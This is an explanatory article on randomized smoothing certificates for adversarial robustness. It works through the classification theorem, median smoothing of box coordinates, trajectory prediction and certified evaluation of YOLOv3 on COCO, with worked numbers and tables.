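# Randomized smoothing certificates for object detection and semantic segmentation

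## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that no small change to an input can alter a machine-learning model's output. It runs a neural network many times on copies of one image, each with different random noise added to its pixels, and combines the results into a single output. The more closely the results agree, the larger the image change that provably leaves the combined output unchanged. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. They later extended it to two kinds of model that driving systems depend on: object detectors, which locate things in an image, and semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel.

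### Adversarial perturbations and their size

A neural network that is accurate on ordinary photographs can still fail on a copy that looks identical to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that imperceptible changes to a test image could be chosen to alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added that networks give these wrong answers with high confidence, and attributed the errors to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up. Attackers usually find these changes with the same gradient calculations that engineers use to train the network.

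Detectors and segmentation networks are also vulnerable to small adversarial changes in pixel values. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, found that almost every segmentation model failed completely when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A few detectors with large feature-extracting networks were more robust.

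Proving anything about "small" changes requires a measure of size. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise uses the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a change of l2 norm 1.0 could move one pixel value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A change of the same norm spread evenly over a colour image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, a size common in driving data, moves each value by about a tenth of a step. An attack that moves every value of that image by 8 steps has an l2 norm of about 79. Certified radii in this field are mostly around 1 or below, so they cover faint or very concentrated changes but fall far short of the benchmark's attack.

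Many defences against adversarial examples are empirical. The best known, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training set. Testing such a defence can show only that a particular attack failed, and stronger attacks have broken many of these defences. A certificate covers every change within a stated radius, however the attacker finds it.

### What detectors and segmentation networks output

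An object detector takes an image and returns a variable-length list of boxes, each with a class label and a score. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual pipeline. The network has many output heads, each producing one candidate box. There are far more heads than objects, so several candidates typically cover the same object. A filter called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It discards every box whose objectness score (the network's estimate that the box contains anything) falls below a cutoff, moves the highest-scoring remaining box to the output, deletes all boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats until no boxes remain. Each box in the output consists of four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners.

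Intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of overlap, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. If two 100 × 100 pixel boxes are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, which gives an IoU of 0.67. An offset of a third of the width lowers the IoU to 0.5.

Average precision uses IoU to score the whole detector. For one class, evaluators rank all the detector's boxes across the test set by confidence score. They count a box as correct if its IoU with a true object of that class exceeds a cutoff, often 0.5, and no higher-ranked box has already been matched to that object. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve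 of precision against recall, and detection papers usually report its mean over the classes. Missed objects and false detections both lower average precision, and false detections lower it more when their confidence scores are high.

A semantic segmentation network has a more regular output, with one class for every pixel, always in the same place. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) treats the network as a function from N pixels to N labels, which makes it N classifiers that share an input. The standard benchmark for driving is Cityscapes, which contains street scenes filmed from a car in 50 cities. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 classes and uses 19 for evaluation.

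In semantic segmentation, IoU is computed by counting pixels. For each class, Cordts and colleagues divide the number of pixels correctly given that class by the number that have it in the prediction, the ground truth or both, with both counts totalled over the test set. Mean IoU is the average over classes. Because every class has equal weight, a network cannot get a high mean IoU by doing well only on road and sky. When Cordts and colleagues ignored the image and predicted the most frequent label at each position, they got a mean IoU of roughly 10%. Within a class, a pedestrian close to the camera still counts for much more than one far down the street, because larger objects cover more pixels.

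### The smoothed model

Smoothing starts from an ordinary trained network, the base model, and defines a new predictor from it, the smoothed model. In the classification setting of Cohen and colleagues, let f be the base model and x an image. Add to every pixel value an independent draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed model g returns the class that f is most likely to output on such a noisy copy:

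g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

The noise is much larger than the attacks it guards against. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise at σ = 0.25 typically has an l2 norm of about 97, while certified radii at that noise level stay around or below 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest picturing the large random perturbation as drowning out the small adversarial one.

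Networks trained only on clean images tend to do badly on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added Gaussian noise. Accuracy still falls as σ grows. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed models reached 67% accuracy at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00. However, larger noise levels allow larger certified radii. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly and certifies out to that radius. It was 49% at radius 0.5 (with σ = 0.25) and 12% at radius 3.0 (with σ = 1.00). High-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which should help with street scenes.

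### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose that, on noisy copies of x, the base model outputs its most likely class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed model returns the same class for every image within l2 distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28, and the value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network, but the formula also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. All the other classes together have probability 1 − pA, so 1 − pA is always an upper bound on pB, and using it shortens the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

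The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the share of the cloud on which f outputs the top class cannot change much. This holds even if f is very unstable at single points.

The only known fact about f is that it outputs the top class on a fraction pA of the original cloud, so the bound must hold for every base model with that property. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best statistical test between two distributions, the top class's share falls the most when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation δ, with the top class on the side that the perturbation moves away from. The top class then keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm of δ. It still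 wins as long as this probability exceeds one half, which is equivalent to ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, for instance, the radius is 0.32. A perturbation of size 0.25 could lower the top class's share of the noisy copies from 90% to 61% at worst. At size 0.32, the guaranteed share falls to 50% and the prediction is no longer certified.

Earlier analyses of the same construction gave smaller radii. This one is tight, meaning that for any perturbation longer than R, there is some base model with the same pA and pB whose smoothed version changes its answer. A better certificate therefore needs more information about the base model, or different noise. The shortened formula gives a smaller radius than the full one when several classes compete. For example, with σ = 0.25, pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.19 and the shortened one gives 0.06.

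The theorem does not depend on how f works internally. Methods that propagate bounds through a network layer by layer restrict the architecture and become computationally demanding as the network grows, whereas smoothing only needs to run the network. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) ranks smoothing as the state of the art in robustness certification for this reason. The guarantee applies to g, not to a single run of f on the clean image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certified label can still be wrong, because a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest class-changing image.

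### Estimating the vote by sampling

The probability pA has to come from a finite number of samples, each of them one forward pass of the base model on one noisy copy. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses one set of samples to guess the class and another to test the guess, in four steps:

1. Draw a small set of samples (100 in their experiments) and take the most frequent class as a guess at the top class.
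2. Draw a fresh, much larger set of n samples (100,000 in their experiments) and count how many give the guessed class.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA, with failure probability α (0.001 in their experiments).
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no label.

The two sets of samples must be separate. If a class is chosen because it was the most frequent in one set, its frequency in that set will tend to overstate its true probability, so a confidence bound computed from the same samples would not be valid. If the first step picks the wrong class, the procedure abstains, except with probability at most α, because only the most probable class can have a probability above one half.

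Certification systems normally compute the lower bound with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method for estimating a proportion. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) defines the lower bound for a class that appears in k of n samples as the smallest probability p at which a count of k or more would still occur with probability greater than α (strictly, the infimum of such values). The method excludes smaller values of p because they would make a count that high too unlikely.

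If the certified radius is valid, the smoothed model gives the same answer for every perturbation within it. The radius is valid with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise drawn during certification. This probability describes the procedure over repeated runs, and Voráček notes that such confidence intervals give no guarantee about any individual estimate after the fact.

Cohen and colleagues have a faster procedure for users who want only the smoothed model's label. It draws n samples and returns the leading class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant. With 100 samples on ImageNet, it took 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 110 seconds for a full certificate, and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who perturbs an image by just under the certified radius may be able to push the top class down to barely over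 half of the noisy copies. The true smoothed answer is then unchanged, but the sampled version often abstains.

### How the number of samples caps the radius

The radius is largest when every sample gives the same class. If each sample gives that class with probability p, the probability that all n samples do is pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ equals α, which is α^(1/n). With 100 samples and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933, so at σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.933), or about 0.375. More samples raise the bound.

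| Samples n, all agreeing | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Even if the base model in this example were perfectly stable, with an infinite true radius, sampling would limit the certified radius to these values. Increasing computation a thousandfold multiplies the radius by about 2.5. If one of 100 samples yields a different prediction, the bound falls to 0.911 and the radius to 0.34.

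This ceiling appears in published plots of certified accuracy against radius, where accuracy declines gradually and then drops to zero at the largest radius that the sample count allows. Voráček attributes part of the drop to the confidence interval, which is more cautious than necessary for proportions near 1. With 100 samples, if the true value is above 0.933, the interval always contains it, although containing it 99.9% of the time would suffice. His randomized version of the interval removes this excess caution and gives strictly stronger certificates.

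The sample count matters less for images on which the base model's predictions vary under noise. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) approximates the expected radius by subtracting a sampling penalty from pA before applying Φ⁻¹. The penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. If pA is 0.9 and σ is 0.25, then 1,000 samples give a radius of about 0.28, compared with 0.32 with unlimited sampling. Across the paper's experiments on two image datasets, using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduced the radius by about 20%. However, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still describes tens of thousands of passes per input as typical, and proposes a reformulation that reduces the computation nearly tenfold.

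### From one label to boxes and pixels

Everything so far relies on the base model returning one class from a fixed list, so that a majority vote can be taken over the samples. A detector returns coordinates, and two noisy copies of an image will rarely put the corner of a box at exactly the same place, so no value gets a majority. Chiang and colleagues take the median of the coordinates rather than the mean, because a few extreme outputs can shift a mean a long way, which makes any guarantee about it weak. A detector's list of boxes is also unordered and varies in length. The first box may be a cyclist in one sample and a parked van in the next, and a third sample may miss the cyclist entirely. The method therefore has to group corresponding boxes across samples before it can compute any statistics on them.

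Voting still works for segmentation because each pixel has a class, but every pixel needs its own vote. *MCFNet* (2023), a paper on a fast segmentation network, gives the size of Cityscapes images as up to 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, or about 2.1 million. The same noisy copies can be used for every pixel, but the failure probabilities add up. At α = 0.001 per pixel, an image could have about 2,100 false certificates on average, so there would be no useful guarantee that all its certificates hold at once. Dividing α by the number of pixels restores that guarantee, but Fischer and colleagues found that avoiding abstention then takes prohibitively many samples. The division also doesn't help with pixels on the border between two objects, where the base model's prediction changes from one noisy copy to the next, and a single unstable pixel is enough to prevent certification of the whole image.

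## Certifying a number: median smoothing of box coordinates

The left edge of a detected car is a number, say 208 pixels from the left side of the image. To certify such a coordinate, the user chooses a radius R in advance, and the procedure computes an interval that the smoothed coordinate cannot leave under any image change of l2 norm up to R. A narrower interval makes the certificate more useful. In classification, the procedure instead computes how much the image can change while the output stays fixed.

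### Why averaging gives weak bounds

The simplest smoothed coordinate is the average over the noisy copies. Suppose the base model's output always lies between l and u. Let g(x) be the average output, and let m = (g(x) − l)/(u − l) be its position within that range, as a fraction. Chiang and colleagues adapt an earlier result on smoothed classifiers to show that, for every image change δ of norm at most R,

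l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − R/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + R/σ).

This is the first section's bound on a class's share of the vote, rescaled from the range 0 to 1 to the range l to u. The rescaling makes the bound loose. For example, Chiang and colleagues use σ = 0.25 and R = 0.36 for detectors, so R/σ is 1.44, Φ(−1.44) is 0.075 and Φ(1.44) is 0.925. If the image is 416 pixels wide and the average is 208, the interval runs from about 31 to 385 pixels, which is 85% of the image's width.

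The bound is this wide because it uses only the average and the range. If a base model puts the edge at 0 on half the noisy copies and at 416 on the other half, its average is also 208, and an attack could move that average to 385. A detector whose outputs all fall within a few pixels of 208 has the same average and range, so it gets the same interval. The width also depends on where the edge is. An average of 20 pixels gives an interval from about 0 to 171, roughly half as wide, so the bound is loosest for edges in the middle of the image. If the output has no upper or lower limit, the formula gives no bound.

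### The percentile bound

Chiang and colleagues prove their bound for the median as one case of a result about percentiles. The p-th percentile h_p(x) is the smallest value y such that the base model's output is at most y on at least a share p of the noisy copies. (For outputs that jump between separate values, the lower bound needs a slightly different definition; for continuous outputs the two coincide.) The median is h_0.5. Their lemma states that, for every δ of norm less than R,

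h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so a and b are Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ). At R/σ = 1.44, the median on any attacked image lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles on the clean image.

The proof turns the number into a yes-or-no question, to which the classification bound applies. For the upper limit it runs as follows.

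1. Let t = h_b(x), the b-th percentile on the clean image. Define an indicator that is 1 when the base model's output is at most t and 0 otherwise.
2. By the definition of a percentile, the indicator equals 1 on at least a share b of the noisy copies of x.
3. The indicator is a classifier with two classes. An image change of norm up to R can therefore lower that share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − R/σ) at worst.
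4. Since Φ⁻¹(b) = Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ, the two R/σ terms cancel and the worst-case share is exactly p.
5. So at least a share p of the outputs on the attacked image are still at most t. The p-th percentile there is the smallest value with this property, and cannot exceed t.

The lower limit follows by the same argument in the other direction.

Suppose that in the running example the outputs follow a normal distribution around 208 with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles then lie 1.44 standard deviations from the centre, so no attack within the radius can move the median by more than 7.2 pixels. The interval for the average extended 177 pixels to each side. No method could prove a smaller bound than 7.2 pixels from the same information. If the base model is a linear function of the pixel values, its outputs have exactly this distribution, and an attack of norm R along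 its gradient moves the median by the full 7.2 pixels.

The median also tolerates some wild outputs. If the detector places the edge at 416 in 3% of the noisy copies, perhaps because it detected another object, the average rises by about 6 pixels, the median rises by 0.2, and the certified upper limit goes from 215.2 to 216.4. But if the share of wild outputs reaches 10%, the 92.5th percentile is one of them and the upper limit jumps to 416. The width of the interval therefore depends on whether more than 7.5% of the outputs stray on either side. Chiang and colleagues keep the outputs concentrated by putting a denoiser, a network that removes most of the added noise, in front of the detector. The theorem allows this because the denoiser and detector together form a base model.

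### Computing the percentiles from samples

As in classification, the exact values have to be estimated from samples. Chiang and colleagues sort the n sampled outputs and pick one far enough up the list to lie above the true b-th percentile with high confidence. The k-th smallest value falls short of that percentile only if at least k of the outputs do. Each output falls below it independently with probability b, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The procedure chooses the smallest k for which

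P(Binomial(n, b) ≤ k − 1) ≥ the required confidence.

(The paper's printed sum runs from 1 to k instead of 0 to k − 1, which puts the upper limit one position too low.) With 2,000 samples, about 1,850 outputs should fall below the 92.5th percentile, give or take 12. At the paper's confidence level of 99.999%, the upper limit is the 1,899th sorted value and, by symmetry, the lower limit is the 102nd. These are near the 95th and 5th percentiles of the sample, so in the running example sampling error widens the margin from 7.2 to about 8.2 pixels. It also lowers the tolerable share of wild outputs on each side from 7.5% to about 5%.

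This calculation is exact for any continuous distribution of outputs. A box needs eight such limits, two for each of its four coordinates, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 8 in 100,000.

The sample count also limits the radius that can be certified, as it does in classification. At R/σ = 1.44, it takes at least 148 samples for even the largest to be a safe upper limit at this confidence. With 2,000 samples and σ = 0.25, the procedure can give a finite interval only for radii up to about 0.63.

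The lemma bounds the exact median, but the detector reports the median of its samples. In the running example, the two typically differ by about 0.14 pixels.

### A better certificate for averages

The 354-pixel interval condemns averaging only when nothing is known about the outputs except their range. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, bound the average from its variance instead. If C is the variance of the base model's output over the noise, their formula, rearranged, limits the shift of the average to

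√C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1).

With a standard deviation of 5 pixels and R/σ = 1.44, the average can move by at most about 13 pixels. This bound is nearly double the median's 7.2, but it is usable and requires no limit on the output. Zhang and Frank tighten it further by estimating the length of the smoothed model's gradient, which measures how steeply its output changes with the image. In the running example, their formula gives a bound between 7.2 and 13 pixels depending on the gradient, and reaches 7.2 when the base model is linear.

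Zhang and Frank tested the approach on a network that predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. The version using the mean, variance, gradient and output range certified an average radius of 0.21, compared with 0.12 for α-smoothing, which discards extreme outputs before averaging. Their confidence intervals for the variance and gradient rely on a normal approximation, which they acknowledge does not guarantee validity for a finite sample. When they attacked 100 certified digits, they found two for which a change smaller than the certified radius moved the output beyond the tolerance, which they attribute to estimation error. The sorted-value limits for the median need no such approximation, which is an advantage when the certificate has to support a safety claim.

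### Certifying a whole output at once

According to Chiang and colleagues, one advantage of the median is that it always returns a value the base model produced. If the model predicts one box for 60% of the samples and another for 40%, the median picks the first, whereas the average gives a box between the two. But this property holds for each coordinate separately. With three or more candidate boxes, the four medians can come from different boxes, and the assembled box may match none of the model's predictions.

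*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021), by two of the same researchers, treats the output as a whole and requires only a distance between outputs that obeys the triangle inequality. For boxes, it uses one minus the IoU, known as the Jaccard distance. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball, under this distance, that contains the outputs of at least half the noisy copies.

The certificate uses a radius r such that the ball of radius r around the clean centre, which is the smoothed output for the clean image, would still contain more than half of the outputs after any image change of norm up to R. By the same bound as before, a ball that holds slightly more than a share Φ(R/σ) of the clean outputs is large enough. For an attacked image within this norm, the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs must share some output y with the ball around the clean centre,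 which holds more than half. The clean centre is within r of y. The attacked centre is also within r of y, because its ball is the smallest that holds half of the outputs and so has radius at most r. The two centres are therefore at most 2r apart.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is computationally intractable for general distances. Kumar and Goldstein instead take the sampled output with the smallest median distance to all the others, which at worst doubles the radius of the ball and weakens the guarantee from 2r to 3r. For a single coordinate, the median gives a tighter guarantee. In the running example, r is about 8.9 pixels, so the guarantee is 18 pixels with the exact ball and 27 with the approximation, compared with 7.2 for the median.

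In exchange for that looseness, the method bounds overlap directly. Kumar and Goldstein certified the boxes of MTCNN, a pretrained face detector, on photographs of celebrities. With R/σ = 2 and radii up to 0.5, the median certificate over 50 photographs guaranteed an IoU of at least 80% between the attacked box and the detector's own clean box, which may itself be misplaced. The experiment certified one box per photograph, so it did not have to match several objects across samples. Across all their experiments, smoothing and certifying one example took one to three minutes on a single GPU.

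### Median smoothing beyond detection

The median bound applies to any model that outputs a number, so later work has used it outside detection. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) and *FS-IQA* (2025) apply it to networks that score image quality, and *FS-IQA* adds the noise to internal features instead of pixels. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a network picks a noise level for each image, and median smoothing bounds how much an attacker can change that level.

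The use closest to driving is pedestrian trajectory prediction. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) smoothed three networks that use a person's last nine positions to predict the next twelve, which cover 4.8 seconds. The noise and the attack alter the tracked positions, not the camera pixels. The radius was 0.1 metres over all nine positions combined, which allows an error of about 3 centimetres in each position if the attacker spreads the error evenly.

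Averaging requires a range, and a predicted position has no natural one. Bahari and colleagues therefore clipped each output to the extremes that the network produced on its training data. Even so, the median gave considerably narrower intervals than the mean. Their results with the median were:

| Network | Final error, base model | Final error, smoothed | Certified worst-case final error | Collisions, smoothed | Certified collisions |
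|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Final error is the distance between the last predicted position and the true one. The certified collision rate is the share of scenes in which at least one neighbour is inside the region that the certificate allows for the predicted person. Smoothing increases the final error by only 2 to 9 centimetres. However, in about half of these crowded scenes the certified regions are too wide to rule out a collision, although the smoothed networks predict a collision in only about a tenth. At a final error of 1.2 metres, denoising with a simple signal filter cut the half-width of EqMotion's certified region from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. Bahari and colleagues developed a diffusion-based denoiser for the 2025 publication.

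These intervals are also less certain than the ones for boxes. Bahari and colleagues used 100 samples, which kept the computation below 0.1 seconds per trajectory. Their published algorithm takes the percentiles directly from the formula and has no failure probability among its inputs, so it does not appear to allow for sampling error. The box method allowed for this error by moving its limits from the 92.5th to the 95th percentile.

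*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) returns to voting. It calls a prediction safe if its average distance from the true path is below a threshold, counts the safe predictions among the noisy samples, and applies the classification formula to a lower bound on the safe share. This can cover every path that a network considers possible, whereas Bahari and colleagues certify only the best one. In one street scene with σ = 0.3, two of four networks reached the sampling ceiling of 0.73 at a threshold of 2 metres. AgentFormer got no certificate at 2 metres and a radius of 0.70 at 5 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. The vote requires the true future path, which is available in a test set but not to a moving vehicle. Median smoothing of a single predicted path needs only the network's outputs, so a vehicle could compute the interval while driving.

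## Certifying a whole detector: YOLOv3 on COCO

To certify a whole detector, Chiang and colleagues had to turn a list of boxes that varies in length and order into coordinates that correspond from one noisy copy of the image to the next. They built the conversion around YOLOv3, a fast detector from 2018, and tested it on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects in 80 classes.

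### One image through the pipeline

Suppose a photograph shows, from left to right, a traffic light, a bus and a pedestrian. Chiang and colleagues process it in six steps:

1. They make 2,000 copies and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to each.
2. A denoiser, which another group had already trained for this noise level, cleans each copy.
3. YOLOv3 runs on each cleaned copy, including its non-maximum suppression, and returns a list of labelled boxes.
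4. An encoding step writes each list into a vector of fixed length, with five entries per box: four coordinates and a label.
5. For every entry, the procedure sorts the 2,000 values and reads off the median and the two certified limits. At a radius of 0.36, these limits are the 102nd and 1,899th values.
6. It converts the medians back into boxes, each with a certified interval for every edge.

Steps 2 to 4 form the base model. The percentile lemma holds for any base model, so non-maximum suppression needs no separate analysis and the detector needs no retraining.

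### Keeping each box in the same slot

The percentiles are useful only if an entry refers to the same object in nearly all 2,000 vectors. If the encoding lists the boxes from left to right, the traffic light comes first, then the bus, then the pedestrian. The detector finds the bus and the pedestrian in every copy but misses the traffic light in 20% of them. In those 400 copies, the bus moves into the first slot and the pedestrian into the second, and the third stays empty. This shifts the certified limits, which lie near the 5th and 95th percentiles of the samples. The interval for the first slot then stretches from the traffic light to the bus, and the interval for the second from the bus to the pedestrian. The bus and the pedestrian lose their certificates even though their detections are stable.

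Chiang and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting and binning the boxes. They sort by box centre, first vertically and then horizontally, because they found horizontal position more informative. The alternative, sorting by objectness score, lets boxes swap places whenever noise changes their scores. Binning splits the list by label, by cell of a 3 × 3 grid over the image, or by both. With label bins, the traffic light has its own list, so missing it no longer affects the bus. However, objects with the same label in the same grid cell still share a list, and an object near a cell border can land in different cells on different copies, both of which could happen with a row of parked cars.

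Unused slots are filled with infinity, which gives all vectors the same length and makes a disappearing box show up in the percentiles. If at least 102 of the 2,000 copies leave a slot empty, its 1,899th value is infinite, and the certificate cannot rule out an attack that removes the box. If at least 102 copies fill a slot, its lower limit is finite, and the certificate cannot rule out an attack that puts a box there. A real object must therefore appear in about 95% of the noisy copies to be certified, while a spurious box that appears in about 5% counts as a possible false detection.

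The label is a fifth coordinate, and it gets a certificate only if its lower and upper limits are equal. The limits must be equal because class numbers have no meaningful order. If car, bus and truck have the numbers 2, 5 and 7, and the samples split 45% car, 10% bus and 45% truck, the median label is "bus". At these settings, equal limits require at least 1,798 of the 2,000 samples to agree. With label bins, every box in a list has the same label, so the limits are always equal. An attack that changes a box's class then removes a box from one list and adds one to another.

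### The worst-case overlap

The certified intervals describe a family of boxes that an attack might produce. Chiang and colleagues call a detection certifiably correct if its label is certified and the worst box in this family has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. If the intervals are so wide that the left edge could reach the right edge, or the top edge the bottom, the worst-case IoU is zero. Otherwise, Chiang and colleagues take the smallest IoU among the 16 boxes formed by placing each edge at one end of its interval.

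Sixteen boxes are enough because, with the other three edges fixed, IoU rises as an edge moves towards its true position and falls as it moves away. The lowest IoU over an edge's interval is therefore at one of the interval's two ends. Four edges with two ends each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

For example, a smoothed box that exactly matches a 40-by-40-pixel object has a certified interval of 8 pixels to either side of each edge, about the same margin as in the previous section's example. In each dimension, the attack can shrink the box to 24 pixels, stretch it to 56, or shift it by 8 pixels either way.

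| Change in the two directions | Combinations | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk in both | 1 | 576 | 1,600 | 0.36 |
| Shrunk in one, shifted in the other | 4 | 768 | 1,792 | 0.43 |
| Shifted in both | 4 | 1,024 | 2,176 | 0.47 |
| Shrunk in one, stretched in the other | 2 | 960 | 1,984 | 0.48 |
| Stretched in one, shifted in the other | 4 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 0.50 |
| Stretched in both | 1 | 1,600 | 3,136 | 0.51 |

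The smallest value is 0.36, so this detection does not count as certifiably correct, even though the smoothed box is perfect. With the same margin, a perfectly placed box around a 100 × 100 object has a worst-case IoU of 0.71 and passes. The smallest square object that can pass is about 55 pixels wide. Distant pedestrians and vehicles are the hardest to certify unless the margins shrink along with the objects.

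This calculation requires the true box, so researchers can do it on a test set, but a vehicle cannot do it on the road, where it would have only the intervals.

### Certified precision, recall and average precision

Chiang and colleagues summarize the results over a test set with two ratios:

- Certified recall is the number of certifiably correct detections divided by the number of true objects.
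- Certified precision is the number of certifiably correct detections divided by the largest number of detections that any attack within the radius could produce.

The second denominator is a count of slots. The paper calls these "certifiably non-empty", but an upper limit has to include every slot that an attack could fill. The published figures fit this broader count, because the maximum they imply is well above the number of boxes on clean images.

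The exact precision–recall curve is difficult to compute because the objectness cutoff affects which boxes are sorted and binned. Chiang and colleagues therefore evaluate the smoothed detector at five cutoffs and add up the area under the resulting steps, which gives a lower bound on the average precision. They calculate certified average precision the same way, using certified precision and recall.

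### Results on 5,000 images

The main experiment used 5,000 COCO images, with σ = 0.25, 2,000 samples per image and a certified radius of 0.36. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 416 × 416 colour image, moves each pixel value by about an eighth of one step on the 0–255 scale. With location sorting, both kinds of binning and the denoiser, the results were:

| Objectness cutoff | Precision | Recall | Certified precision | Certified recall |
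|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 91.9% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 11.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 13.3% |
| 0.4 | 81.7% | 29.2% | 21.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.2 | 71.9% | 34.2% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| 0.1 | 60.3% | 37.9% | 10.1% | 14.7% |

With no attack, YOLOv3's average precision fell by about a third after smoothing, from 48.66% to about 32%. Measuring at only five cutoffs explains little of this drop, since a finer curve over the same range could add at most about 3 percentage points. Cutoffs below 0.1 might add a little more.

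The certified average precision was about 4.2%. The first step contributes 11.4% × 29.7%, or 3.4 percentage points, and the others add 0.8. False detections are much of the reason the figure is so low. At a cutoff of 0.8, the smoothed detector outputs about 227 boxes for every 1,000 true objects, and 209 of them are correct. The certificates guarantee that 114 of those 209 objects, more than half, stay correctly detected under any attack within the radius. But they also allow up to 385 boxes in total, most of which could be wrong. For a vehicle that must not miss a pedestrian, certified recall is the more relevant figure, although false detections can also cause dangerous braking.

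Lowering the cutoff normally raises recall, but here certified recall levels off at about 15% and then falls slightly. A likely reason is that low-scoring boxes appear and disappear as the noise changes, which pushes other boxes out of their slots.

Chiang and colleagues also varied the radius, using only the first 500 images and a cutoff of 0.8. As the radius grew from 0.10 to 0.50, certified recall fell from 13.5% to 6.8%, and certified precision fell much faster, from 63% to 16%. Over the same range, the number of boxes an attack might produce rose from about 210 to 430 per 1,000 true objects, compared with 180 on clean images.

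The first version of the study used only those 500 images. A conference reviewer of Chiang and colleagues' paper objected that the images might not be representative and that the differences between sorting methods were smaller than the statistical error. Results on the full test set supported the first concern. Recall on clean images at the 0.8 cutoff was 16.1% on the first 500 images and 20.9% on all 5,000.

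### What each component contributes

Chiang and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time. These ablations show how much the result depends on the encoding and the denoiser. Each cell gives average precision followed by certified average precision.

| Bins | Sorted by objectness | Sorted by location | Sorted by location, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% / 1.24% | 21.5% / 1.24% | 5.9% / 0.14% |
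| Label | 25.3% / 2.67% | 29.8% / 3.32% | 8.6% / 0.32% |
| Grid cell | 27.5% / 3.23% | 28.9% / 2.67% | 8.0% / 0.32% |
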